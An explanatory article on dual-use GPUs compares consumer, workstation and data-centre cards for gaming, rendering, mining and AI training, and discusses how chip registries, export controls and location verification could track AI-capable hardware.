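# Dual-use GPUs: graphics processors that serve AI training, gaming, rendering and cryptocurrency mining

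## What is a dual-use GPU, and what does tracking one mean?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes on a screen, and many people still buy them mainly for games. The same hardware can render a film, mine some cryptocurrencies or train a neural network, the kind of mathematical model behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). In debates about tracking AI hardware, a dual-use GPU is one that is useful both for AI and for other work.

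Several researchers have proposed a chip registry that records who owns each AI-capable chip, which sellers and buyers would update whenever a chip changed hands. Chips that only AI companies want would be fairly easy to track this way, but it would be harder to track graphics cards that are powerful enough for AI and sold in shops to gamers.

### Pixels and matrices

A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels. To draw one frame of a game, a GPU calculates the colour of each pixel from the shapes, lights and surfaces in the scene. At 60 frames a second, it calculates roughly 500 million colours every second. The colour of one pixel rarely depends on the colour of the next, so the GPU can work on thousands of pixels at once.

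Neural networks consist largely of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and a network processes an input mostly by multiplying matrices together. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, the entry in row i and column j of their product is

c<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i1</sub>b<sub>1j</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>b<sub>2j</sub> + … + a<sub>in</sub>b<sub>nj</sub>

Each entry in the product of two n × n matrices takes n multiplications and about n additions. With n = 4,096, the product has about 17 million entries and takes about 137 billion operations. No entry depends on any other, so a GPU can compute many of them at once, much as it computes many pixels at once to fill a screen.

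*Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck, Garland and colleagues, 2008) describes how one chip can handle both graphics and other computation. The programmer writes instructions for a single thread, meaning one sequence of steps, and the GPU runs thousands of copies. In graphics, one thread shades one fragment of a pixel. In the paper's matrix example, one thread computes one row of the answer. The chips of that time ran threads in groups of 32, with every thread in a group carrying out the same instruction together. If threads in a group took different branches of the program, the chip ran each branch in turn and lost speed. GPUs therefore do best on work in which every thread does the same thing to different data.

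The central processing unit (CPU), which runs a computer's ordinary programs, handles a few tens of threads and runs each as fast as possible. A GPU runs each thread more slowly than a CPU but has much greater total output, according to the *Introduction* to Nvidia's CUDA programming guide. More of the GPU's transistors do arithmetic.

### From graphics chip to AI chip

Early graphics chips could perform only the operations fixed in their circuits. By 2003 programmers could run their own code at some stages of the drawing process. Researchers soon tried to use this for other calculations, but they had to go through software interfaces made for graphics, which was notoriously difficult. Nvidia, now the leading designer of GPUs for AI, removed this obstacle with CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its GPUs in a version of C. Nvidia dates CUDA to 2006, when it introduced the first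 chips designed for it, while Nickolls and colleagues say it was released to programmers in 2007.

They also report early results, including a medical scan reconstruction that ran 263 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. The comparison favors the GPU because the CPU version ran serially, and all four authors were working at Nvidia or visiting it. But the programs ran on Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards as well as its professional products, so many people who had bought a card for games already owned a capable parallel computer.

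In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Training on about 1.2 million images took five to six days. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and GPUs became the standard hardware for neural networks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the deep-learning era to around 2010 to 2012 and attributes it to this first use of GPUs for training.

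A network learns during training, when a program feeds it examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside its matrices, after each batch. Inference is using the finished network, for instance to answer a question or produce an image. Training takes more computation than any other step in developing a model, but inference can also use many chips because many copies of the model may run at once. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of extra training on a finished model. A card far too weak to train a leading model may still run or fine-tune a small one. Sastry and colleagues mention that Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, could already run on a phone, though slowly.

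### The parts of a GPU and the units of measurement

A GPU's general arithmetic units are called shader cores, after shaders, the small programs that compute how a surface should look. The same cores can run almost any parallel calculation. Most recent GPUs also have matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. These circuits multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. A shader core can do the same multiplication, but much more slowly.

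A GPU's speed depends on number precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number in the most common format holds about three. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, so AI hardware often computes with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, and a chip can process more of them per second. Any figure for a chip's speed therefore means little without the precision.

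Memory bandwidth is how many bytes a second the chip can move to and from its own memory. Arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly. When a chatbot answers a single user, for example, the GPU has to fetch the weights it uses from memory again for each new word, and bandwidth often limits the speed more than arithmetic does. Interconnect is the set of links that chips use to exchange data. A large model may not fit on one chip, and even if it does, one chip would take far too long to train it, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips that must combine their results after every step.

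A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these that a chip performs each second. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI servers, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to Sastry and colleagues. They use an estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for training GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, and assume that a real training run reaches 30% of the peak speed. On those figures, a single H100 would take about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 of them would take about eleven weeks. A cluster, a group of chips that works as one system, therefore matters more for training large models than any single card.

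GPU makers sell their products in three main families:

- Consumer GPUs are graphics cards sold at retail, mainly for games. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 is a current example.
- Workstation GPUs, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, go to professionals who use them for rendering, design and AI.
- Data-centre GPUs go into servers and mainly do AI work. The H100 belongs here. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 have overtaken it, but researchers still often count computing power in H100s.

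The families overlap because makers reuse much of the same design across them. Nickolls and colleagues wrote in 2008 that Nvidia already used one architecture for products ranging from cheap gaming cards to professional computing products, mostly varying the number of processors and the amount of memory.

Companies also design non-GPU chips solely for neural networks. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official records of AI models, gives Google's TPU as an example. TPUs can't run games, so a registry that tracks them doesn't affect gamers.

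### Why governments and researchers want to know who holds AI chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can send it across the world in minutes, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing power the easiest of the three to govern. Large clusters use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. High-end data-centre AI chips are also a small group, which they estimate at fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

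Much of the current interest in tracking GPUs comes from export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), by Emily Tavenner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviews, points out that such estimates start from the schemes investigators have uncovered, and nobody knows whether the undetected part is half of the total or nine-tenths.

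Other researchers are more concerned with safety. If training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips, a record of large holdings would show regulators which organisations are able to train one. Governments that agreed to limit AI development could use the same record to check one another's compliance.

### Registries, tracking and untracking

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple registry. Owners of AI chips and operators of data centres would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and each sale would add the new owner and location to the record. The paper rates this idea as highly feasible within less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) extends the record from the chip's manufacture to its destruction, and compares this to how states account for nuclear material.

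Either version needs a way to tell individual chips apart. Sastry and colleagues suggest that manufacturers add a physical identifier during production, though they say that how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. Under their proposal, producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. Auditors could then look for diversion, which is when a chip goes to a user or use for which its sale was not allowed.

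Tracking a chip here means keeping its registry entry up to date as it passes from owner to owner. News reports often use the word differently. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), for example, uses it for location devices that US authorities secretly placed in shipments at high risk of diversion. Location verification is a third practice, which checks where a chip is after delivery, for example by timing signals between the chip and trusted servers. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats a central registry as a separate measure and recommends combining the two. A registry can list an owner who no longer has the chip, and a location check that finds the chip in the right country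 doesn't show who controls it.

Location checks track actual use more closely than registries do. Late in 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and report suspected diversion to the government (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Both measures concern advanced AI processors rather than gamers' cards at home.

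Untracking means ending a chip's entry in the registry because its new owner or use seems low-risk. The obvious case is a shop selling one graphics card to one customer. Tracking that card further would cost money and put a private person's purchase into an official record, probably for very little gain in safety. But untracking is hard to reverse, because nobody has to report a resale, and a regulator who later wants to find the card has only the shop's receipt to start from.

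### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export law, "dual-use" describes goods that have both civil and military applications, such as certain machine tools and chemicals. Registry designers instead need to know whether a chip will be used for AI or for something else, and neither use has to be military.

Many GPUs are dual-use in only one of the two senses. An H100 is dual-use in the export-law sense, because the same chip could serve a bank's chatbot or a weapons laboratory, but hardly anyone would buy one to play games. A modest gaming card can run a small AI model as well as a game, but may not interest an export-control official. A powerful consumer card such as the RTX 5090 can be dual-use in both senses, which is probably why people confuse them.

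Sastry and colleagues would leave consumer-scale hardware out of most controls, because frontier AI needs far more computing power than almost any private person can afford. But they note that nothing fundamental prevents someone from linking many gaming GPUs together to train a model, and that a determined group might accept the loss of performance. A shop assistant who sells an RTX 5090 cannot tell whether it will go into a home PC or into a rack with several hundred others. A registry could keep tracking the card through every resale, or it could close the card's entry when the shop sells it and accept some risk. It could also close the entry only after someone had permanently disabled the card's AI features, if that can be done without ruining it for games.

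## Which parts of a GPU do games, rendering, mining and AI training use?

The chip in an RTX 5090 has separate circuits for drawing triangles, tracing rays of light and multiplying matrices. Most programs leave some of them idle. Games, film rendering, cryptocurrency mining and AI training all run at least partly on the shader cores, but they differ in which other parts of the GPU they need and which part limits their speed.

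| Component | Games | Offline rendering | Ethereum mining (until 2022) | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shader cores (general arithmetic) | Often the limit | Often the limit | Light use | Steps between matrix multiplications |
| Raster engines (find the pixels a triangle covers) | Heavy use | Mostly previews | None | None |
| Ray-tracing units (find what a ray of light hits) | Heavy use in some games | Heavy use | None | None |
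| Matrix units | Image enhancement | Removing noise from images | None | Often the limit |
| Memory capacity | Moderate | Often the limit | About 5 GB | Often the limit |
| Memory bandwidth | Important | Important | The limit | Important |
| Interconnect | None | Little | None | Limits large runs |
| Display output | Essential | Only at the artist's desk | None | None |

### Games

A game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. To draw a frame, the shader cores first calculate where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen. Raster engines then find which pixels each triangle covers, a step called rasterisation. The shader cores colour those pixels, with texture units supplying surface patterns such as brick or skin, and raster output units write the results to memory. The display output then sends the picture to the monitor.

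Nvidia's white paper on RTX Blackwell, the design behind the GeForce RTX 50 series, lists 21,760 shader cores, 680 texture units, 176 raster output units and 170 ray-tracing units for the RTX 5090. The raster output units can write about 424 billion pixels a second. A 4K screen at 60 frames a second needs 0.5 billion, so the units could write the whole screen about 850 times per frame. The shader cores have less spare capacity, because their peak of 104.8 trillion operations a second allows about 210,000 operations for each pixel of each frame, and a game with elaborate lighting can use much of that.

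Ray tracing adds the work of following rays of light through the scene to calculate shadows and reflections. For each ray, the program has to find the first triangle the ray hits, out of perhaps millions. The program sorts the triangles into nested boxes so that one test can rule out thousands of them. Ray-tracing units, which Nvidia calls RT cores, run these tests in dedicated circuits, and the shader cores then colour whatever the ray hit. Many recent games also use the matrix units to sharpen the picture or generate extra frames.

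At 60 frames a second, a game has less than 17 milliseconds for each frame. Dividing a frame among several cards uses up part of that time, and Nvidia has dropped the fast card-to-card link from its GeForce cards. Games therefore almost always run on a single GPU.

### Offline rendering

A film studio can spend minutes or hours rendering one frame. Its software uses the shader cores and ray-tracing units much as a game does, but it traces far more rays for each pixel and follows them through more bounces.

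Memory is often the bigger problem. A film scene can contain detailed geometry, and its materials may have several optical layers. Nvidia's white paper on its professional Blackwell cards describes a demonstration in which the standard materials for a lantern and some fabric alone take up 1,110 megabytes. If a scene doesn't fit in the card's memory, the renderer must fetch parts of it from the computer's main memory through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a card and the rest of the machine. The current generation of PCIe, which these cards use, moves 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. The RTX 5090's own memory supplies 1,792 gigabytes a second, or 28 times as much.

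Much of the appeal of a workstation card is its larger memory. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes, compared with 32 on the RTX 5090, while its peak ray-tracing rate is only about 20% higher.

Rendering is also easy to split across many GPUs, because each can work on a different frame without exchanging data with the others. A studio can therefore fill a building with GPUs and connect them with an ordinary network. From outside, such a render farm could look much like an AI cluster, since both hold many GPUs and use a lot of electricity.

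### Mining, and why most of it stopped in 2022

Some cryptocurrencies use a system called proof of work to pay people for keeping their records. Miners combine the latest transactions with a guessed number and run the result through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length output. The first miner to get an output below a set target earns new coins. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's income depends on how many guesses they can make per second.

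Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, is a fixed series of simple operations on 32-bit whole numbers and needs almost no memory. Shader cores handle these operations well, and around 2010 miners moved from CPUs to GPUs. But engineers can also build a fixed series of operations directly into a chip. Companies began selling machines with such chips in 2013, and GPUs soon could not compete. A recent Bitcoin machine makes around 200 trillion guesses a second, while a top gaming card makes something like ten billion. The Bitcoin chips can't run games or train networks, so an AI chip registry doesn't need to cover them.

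Ethereum's designers wanted to keep specialised chips from taking over in the same way. Their algorithm, Ethash, made each guess depend on 64 reads from unpredictable places in a dataset of several gigabytes, far too large for the small, fast memory inside the chip. Each read fetched 128 bytes, so one guess moved 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. That gives a simple ceiling:

guesses per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

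The RTX 3090 has a memory bandwidth of 936 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 114 million guesses a second. Miners typically reported between 100 and 120 million, and the highest figures came from cards whose memory they had sped up beyond the factory setting. The arithmetic units spent most of their time waiting for data, so many miners slowed them down to save electricity. The cards exchanged so little data with the rest of the computer that miners connected six or more to one cheap machine, often over the slowest type of PCIe connection. Specialised Ethash machines also needed fast memory, so their advantage over GPUs was much smaller than that of specialised Bitcoin machines. Nvidia tried to steer miners away from gamers' cards by limiting the cards' mining speed.

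Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake on 15 September 2022. Owners of the currency now lock up coins as a deposit, and the network randomly picks one of them to add the next batch of transactions. This needs no guessing, so an ordinary computer is enough.

Ethereum had been by far the largest source of income for GPU miners. Shortly before the change, its miners were making roughly 900 trillion guesses a second, about as many as nine million RTX 3090s would make. The actual number of GPUs was probably higher, because most were slower than a 3090, though specialised machines made some of the guesses. Other coins could not provide enough income for that many GPUs, because each pays out a roughly fixed amount per day and every new miner reduces the others' share. Many miners switched off their cards or sold them second-hand.

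GPU miners in 2026 mostly mine smaller coins such as Ravencoin and Ergo, whose algorithms suit graphics cards. Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum that kept proof of work, can still be mined on GPUs, but specialised machines compete for its rewards. The income rarely covers much more than the electricity, so GPU mining mainly attracts people who have very cheap power or expect a coin to rise in price. A surge in the price of one of these coins could bring some miners back. Someone who ordered several hundred gaming cards in 2021 was quite likely a miner, but mining is a much less convincing explanation for such an order today.

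### AI training

Training relies mainly on the matrix units, which multiply numbers and add up the products. Nvidia's H100 product page lists a peak of 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second for the shader cores. The matrix units reach about 989 trillion at 16 bits, nearly 15 times as many. The shader cores do the smaller steps between the multiplications.

Memory has to hold much more than the network. A common training method stores five numbers for every weight:

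- the weight in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- the gradient, which is the correction that the latest batch of examples suggests, in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- a more exact copy of the weight in 32 bits (4 bytes)
- two running averages based on earlier gradients, in 32 bits each (8 bytes)

That makes 16 bytes per weight. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs 112 gigabytes before the program has stored any intermediate results, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Programmers can reduce the memory needed on each GPU by storing some of these numbers less precisely or dividing them among several GPUs.

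Bandwidth matters more in some steps than in others. When a GPU multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices at 16 bits, the inputs and the result occupy about 100 megabytes, and the multiplication takes 137 billion operations, or more than 1,300 per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so its matrix units stay busy. Other steps, such as updating the weights, perform only a few operations per byte, so bandwidth determines how long they take.

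Interconnect becomes important when a training run uses many GPUs. In one common arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model, processes different examples and averages its gradients with those of the others. For the model with 7 billion weights, the gradients take up 14 gigabytes, and the usual averaging method has each GPU send about 28 gigabytes and receive as much. This takes at least 0.44 seconds over PCIe. NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, carries 450 gigabytes a second each way on the H100, which cuts the time to about 0.06 seconds. A program can reduce the delay by computing while the data moves, but all the GPUs may still have to wait after every step, and a long run has many thousands of steps.

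Nvidia's H100 white paper (2022) describes PCIe as a bottleneck for training on the scale of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that took eight weeks to train on 2,048 A100s, the H100's predecessor. Nvidia has a reason to stress this point because it sells NVLink, but the arithmetic supports it.

### Four GPUs compared

Blackwell Ultra is the later version of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPU. The table gives the RTX 5090's exact launch price, but the other prices are approximate because Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-centre chips.

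| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | H100 (SXM version) | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit matrix rate with 32-bit sums, trillion FLOP/s | 209.5 | 503.8 | 989 | About 2,500 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other GPUs, both directions together | PCIe, 128 GB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
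| Maximum power | 575 W | 600 W | 700 W | 1,400 W |
| Graphics functions | Full, with display output | Full, with display output | Very few, no display output | Video and image decoders |
| Price | $1,999 at launch, often more in shops | About $8,500 | Roughly $25,000 to $40,000 | Higher than the H100 |

Nvidia's description of Blackwell Ultra lists 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. The table shows half that at 16 bits, the same ratio as on the H100. Rubin, the next generation, reaches 4,000 trillion at 16 bits, according to Nvidia's Vera Rubin page. It has the same amount of memory as Blackwell Ultra but much more memory bandwidth. Nvidia lists 19.2 terabytes a second, while Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* give up to 22.

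Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists an H100 at $2.65 an hour in *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. At that rate, the launch price of an RTX 5090 would pay for about a month of H100 rental.

The "dense" rates in the table assume that the GPU skips no multiplications. Nvidia's matrix units can skip some if two of every four weights are zero, which doubles the peak speed. Nvidia calls this sparsity, and its product page for the H100 lists the doubled figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Networks have zeros in this pattern only if a developer has put them there, so the dense rate is a better guide to ordinary training.

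The advertised rates for gaming cards are further from the training rate. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, 16 times the figure in the table. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two and 4-bit numbers for a factor of four. The remaining factor of two comes from a limit Nvidia places on its GeForce cards.

### Half speed with 32-bit sums

When a matrix unit multiplies 16-bit numbers, it can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Each entry in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is a sum of 4,096 terms, and a 16-bit total is not precise enough for sums that long. In the most common 16-bit format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, so adding 1 to 2,048 rounds back to 2,048. A program that adds up 4,096 ones, one at a time, ends with a total of 2,048. Real matrix units add several products at a time and lose less, but they can still lose small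 terms to rounding. A 32-bit total doesn't have this problem until it reaches about 16.8 million.

Training is sensitive to these losses because it makes many small changes to the weights. Nvidia's first matrix units, introduced in 2017, multiplied 16-bit numbers and added the results in 32-bit precision to limit the losses.

The RTX 5090's matrix units reach 419 trillion operations a second when they add up results in 16-bit precision, but 209.5 trillion when they do so in 32-bit precision. Nvidia's table lists bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use to train language models, only with 32-bit sums, at the lower rate. Older GeForce cards also slow by half with 32-bit sums, from 330 to 165 trillion on the RTX 4090 and from 142 to 71 trillion on the RTX 3090.

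The RTX PRO 6000 has no such drop, although it uses the same chip design, which Nvidia calls GB202. Its matrix units reach 503.8 trillion operations a second with either kind of sum. It also has slightly more working units and a higher clock speed than the RTX 5090, but these explain only a small part of the gap. For each multiprocessor, the block of cores from which Nvidia builds its GPUs, the published figures work out as follows:

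- RTX 5090: 209.5 trillion ÷ (170 multiprocessors × 2.407 billion clock cycles a second) = 512 operations per cycle
- RTX PRO 6000: 503.8 trillion ÷ (188 multiprocessors × 2.617 billion clock cycles a second) = 1,024 operations per cycle

The two cards share a design and differ by a factor of exactly two, which suggests that Nvidia chose the limit to set its products apart from one another, probably to protect sales of the more expensive card. The limit mainly affects training, because games don't need long, exact sums and 16-bit sums are often enough for a finished network. The RTX 5090 runs at full speed even with 32-bit sums at 4-bit precision, which developers use mostly for inference.

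Programmers can recover some of the lost speed by adding short runs of products in 16 bits and then combining the partial sums in 32 bits, though this loses some accuracy. The limit also narrows the gap between the matrix units and the rest of the chip. The shader cores of an RTX 5090 reach 104.8 trillion operations a second at either 16 or 32 bits, so a card with no working matrix units would keep half of its theoretical peak training speed. On an H100, the shader cores provide a much smaller fraction of the peak.

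### Gaming cards can train networks, but an H100 can barely run a game

Even at the lower rate, an RTX 5090 has about a fifth of the H100's peak training speed, just over half its memory bandwidth and 40% of its memory. It can train or fine-tune a small network without modification.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, is poorly suited to games. Nvidia groups its multiprocessors in pairs, and an H100 has 66 pairs. According to Nvidia's technical introduction to the H100 (2022), only two of these pairs can run the shader programs that draw triangles and colour pixels. Those two pairs contain 512 shader cores, about as many as an entry-level graphics card had in 2014, while the RTX 5090 can use all 21,760 of its cores for graphics. The H100 also has no ray-tracing units, no video encoder and no socket for a monitor. It could still run a game if another device output the picture, but a cheap gaming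 card would almost certainly do better.

The H100 also has uses outside AI. Scientific simulations, such as those of the climate, often need 64-bit arithmetic, and the H100 performs 34 trillion such operations a second on its ordinary cores alone. The RTX 5090's GB202 chip runs 64-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of its 32-bit speed, or about 1.6 trillion operations a second. Nvidia writes that it included GB202's 64-bit circuits only so that programs with 64-bit code would work correctly. A buyer of H100s could therefore be a weather service, but is very unlikely to be a gamer.

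This separation of designs has grown over time. When the H100 came out, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* observed that Nvidia seemed to be moving towards separate designs for graphics and computing, as it had done less officially in some earlier generations. The Blackwell generation uses one name for both kinds of chip, but their hardware differs. The graphics chip GB202 is one piece of silicon with 92.2 billion transistors, while the computing chip Blackwell Ultra joins two pieces with a total of 208 billion.

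### Workstation cards do both

The RTX PRO 6000 does not fit this division. It has all the graphics functions of a gaming card and somewhat more of most units than the RTX 5090. Its peak training speed is about half that of an H100, but it has more memory. One card can be split into up to four separate GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each, so that several people or programs can share it without slowing one another down.

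An architecture firm and an AI start-up might therefore order the same card, one for its ray-tracing units and the other for its matrix units, and both might pay extra for the 96 gigabytes of memory. The architecture firm could also render buildings during the day and fine-tune a language model at night. No one could tell this from the card's specifications or the firm's line of business.

The RTX PRO 6000 lacks NVLink, so it exchanges data with other GPUs over PCIe at 128 gigabytes a second. This is a serious handicap in a training run that spans hundreds of GPUs, but it makes no difference to someone who runs or fine-tunes a model that fits on one card.

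## How much AI training can consumer GPUs do?

The usual training method takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, so an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, can train a model of at most 2 billion weights by itself. The limit is 1.5 billion for an RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, and 5 billion for an H100. In practice the limits are lower, because training also needs memory for intermediate results. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, so developers have to split them across many GPUs of either kind. Gaming cards have less memory than an H100, so a model has to be split across more of them, and the links between them are slower.

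### Splitting a model across cards

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from a company that develops AI training over the internet, describes the main ways to divide the work.

Data parallelism gives every card a copy of the model, and the cards average their gradients at every step. If a full copy doesn't fit on one card, developers can divide the weights, gradients and running averages among the cards. A model with 7 billion weights needs 112 gigabytes, so eight cards would hold 14 gigabytes each and fetch the missing parts from one another as needed.

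Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across cards. Each card multiplies the same input by a different part of the matrix, and the cards combine their partial results before continuing. In the usual scheme, they combine results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism divides the network's layers among several cards. The first card runs the first few layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second card, which runs the next few. Once the last card has calculated the error, gradients travel back through the cards in reverse order. The program feeds in a steady stream of texts because each card would be idle most of the time if the cards had to finish one text before starting the next.

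Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The table below shows each method applied to a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, on eight cards, with texts of 4,096 tokens. Each token is assumed to pass between layers as 4,096 16-bit numbers.

| Method | What each card sends | How often | Time over PCIe | Time over a 200 Mbit/s home link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 25 GB of gradients | Once per step | 0.4 seconds | 16 minutes |
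| Tensor parallelism | 7.5 GB of partial results | For every text | 0.12 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Pipeline parallelism | 34 MB of activations or gradients, each way | For every text | 0.0005 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

Eight RTX 5090s running at 30% of their peak speed would need about 0.34 seconds of arithmetic per text, so all three methods are usable inside one computer. Over home connections, tensor parallelism would need five minutes of transfers for each text. Pipeline parallelism comes closest to working, but a card in the middle of the chain would take about 2.7 seconds per text to send activations one way and gradients the other, eight times as long as the arithmetic.

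Very long texts cause a similar problem. Developers can divide one text among several GPUs, which then have to exchange data about the parts they don't hold. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training a model of 800 million weights on texts of 132,000 tokens, using eight A100s. Training over 300 Mbit/s links was more than 20 times slower than over a 100 Gbit/s network. With compression, the slow links were almost as good as the fast ones.

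In large data centres, according to Avraham and colleagues, GPUs in one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second over NVLink, while machines exchange tens of gigabytes a second over specialised networks. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a machine and use pipeline or data parallelism between machines. All the GPUs still have to wait for the slowest one at every step, and a single failure can stop the run. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The same work takes several times as many gaming cards, so a run on them would probably stop more often.

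### How many cards does a large run take?

A run never reaches the peak speed of its GPUs, and its utilisation is the fraction it does reach. The number of cards is then

cards = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

The RTX 5090 peaks at about 210 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit training with 32-bit sums, which run at half speed on GeForce cards. At 30% utilisation, one card performs 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in 100 days, so a 100-day run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need about 1,800 cards. An H100 at 40% utilisation does the work of 6.3 of these RTX 5090s, so the same run would need about 290 H100s.

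Training leading models takes far more computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest estimate it had published as of September 2025. That would take about 920,000 RTX 5090s for 100 days, or about 146,000 H100s for the same period.

The next table varies utilisation. It uses the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999 and a price of $25,000 to $40,000 for the H100. These hardware prices cover only the GPUs. The electricity figures are based on twice the GPUs' rated power, because Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips.

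| GPU and utilisation | GPUs for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Purchase | Power | GPUs for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Purchase | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 10% | 5,500 | $11 million | 6.3 MW | 2.8 million | $5.5 billion | 3.2 GW |
| RTX 5090, 20% | 2,800 | $5.5 million | 3.2 MW | 1.4 million | $2.8 billion | 1.6 GW |
| RTX 5090, 30% | 1,800 | $3.7 million | 2.1 MW | 920,000 | $1.8 billion | 1.1 GW |
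| RTX 5090, 40% | 1,400 | $2.8 million | 1.6 MW | 690,000 | $1.4 billion | 0.8 GW |
| H100, 40% | 290 | $7.3 to $11.7 million | 0.4 MW | 146,000 | $3.7 to $5.9 billion | 0.2 GW |

Whether 30% is realistic depends mostly on where the cards are. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per weight, so 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough to train a model of about 91 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, that model needs 1,460 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 46 RTX 5090s, 61 RTX 4090s or 19 H100s.

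Someone with a warehouse could put eight RTX 5090s in each computer and use eight computers for each copy of the model, which leaves about 9 gigabytes per card for intermediate results. Twenty-nine copies would use 1,856 cards. If each step covered 8.4 million tokens, the arithmetic would take about 39 seconds, and each card would then send about 5.5 gigabytes of gradients. A network with 25 Gbit/s per card, which is ordinary for a data centre, could carry these in under two seconds. Pipeline and tensor traffic would add to the delay, but 30% seems achievable for a capable team.

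If the same 1,856 cards were in private homes, that exchange would take nearly four minutes at 200 Mbit/s. The cards would also have no PCIe connection to one another, so each copy of the model would have to run across a chain of at least 46 homes, and any gamer who switched off their PC would break it.

### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by a large company across several of its own data centres from training by a community over the internet. Companies may want to split training across sites because few places can supply enough electricity for one huge site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. The GPUs in such a run would still be in data centres, which a regulator could find. Consumer GPUs therefore matter mainly for community training.

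Researchers have greatly reduced the data that GPUs must send over the internet during training. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes a method in which the GPUs in a pipeline compress the activations they send. In one test, 64 L4s (small data-centre GPUs) spread across North America, Europe and Asia trained a model with 8 billion weights. Over links of 60 to 350 Mbit/s, training was as fast as in a single cloud region with links of 16 to 27 Gbit/s. Without the compression, it was 13 times slower.

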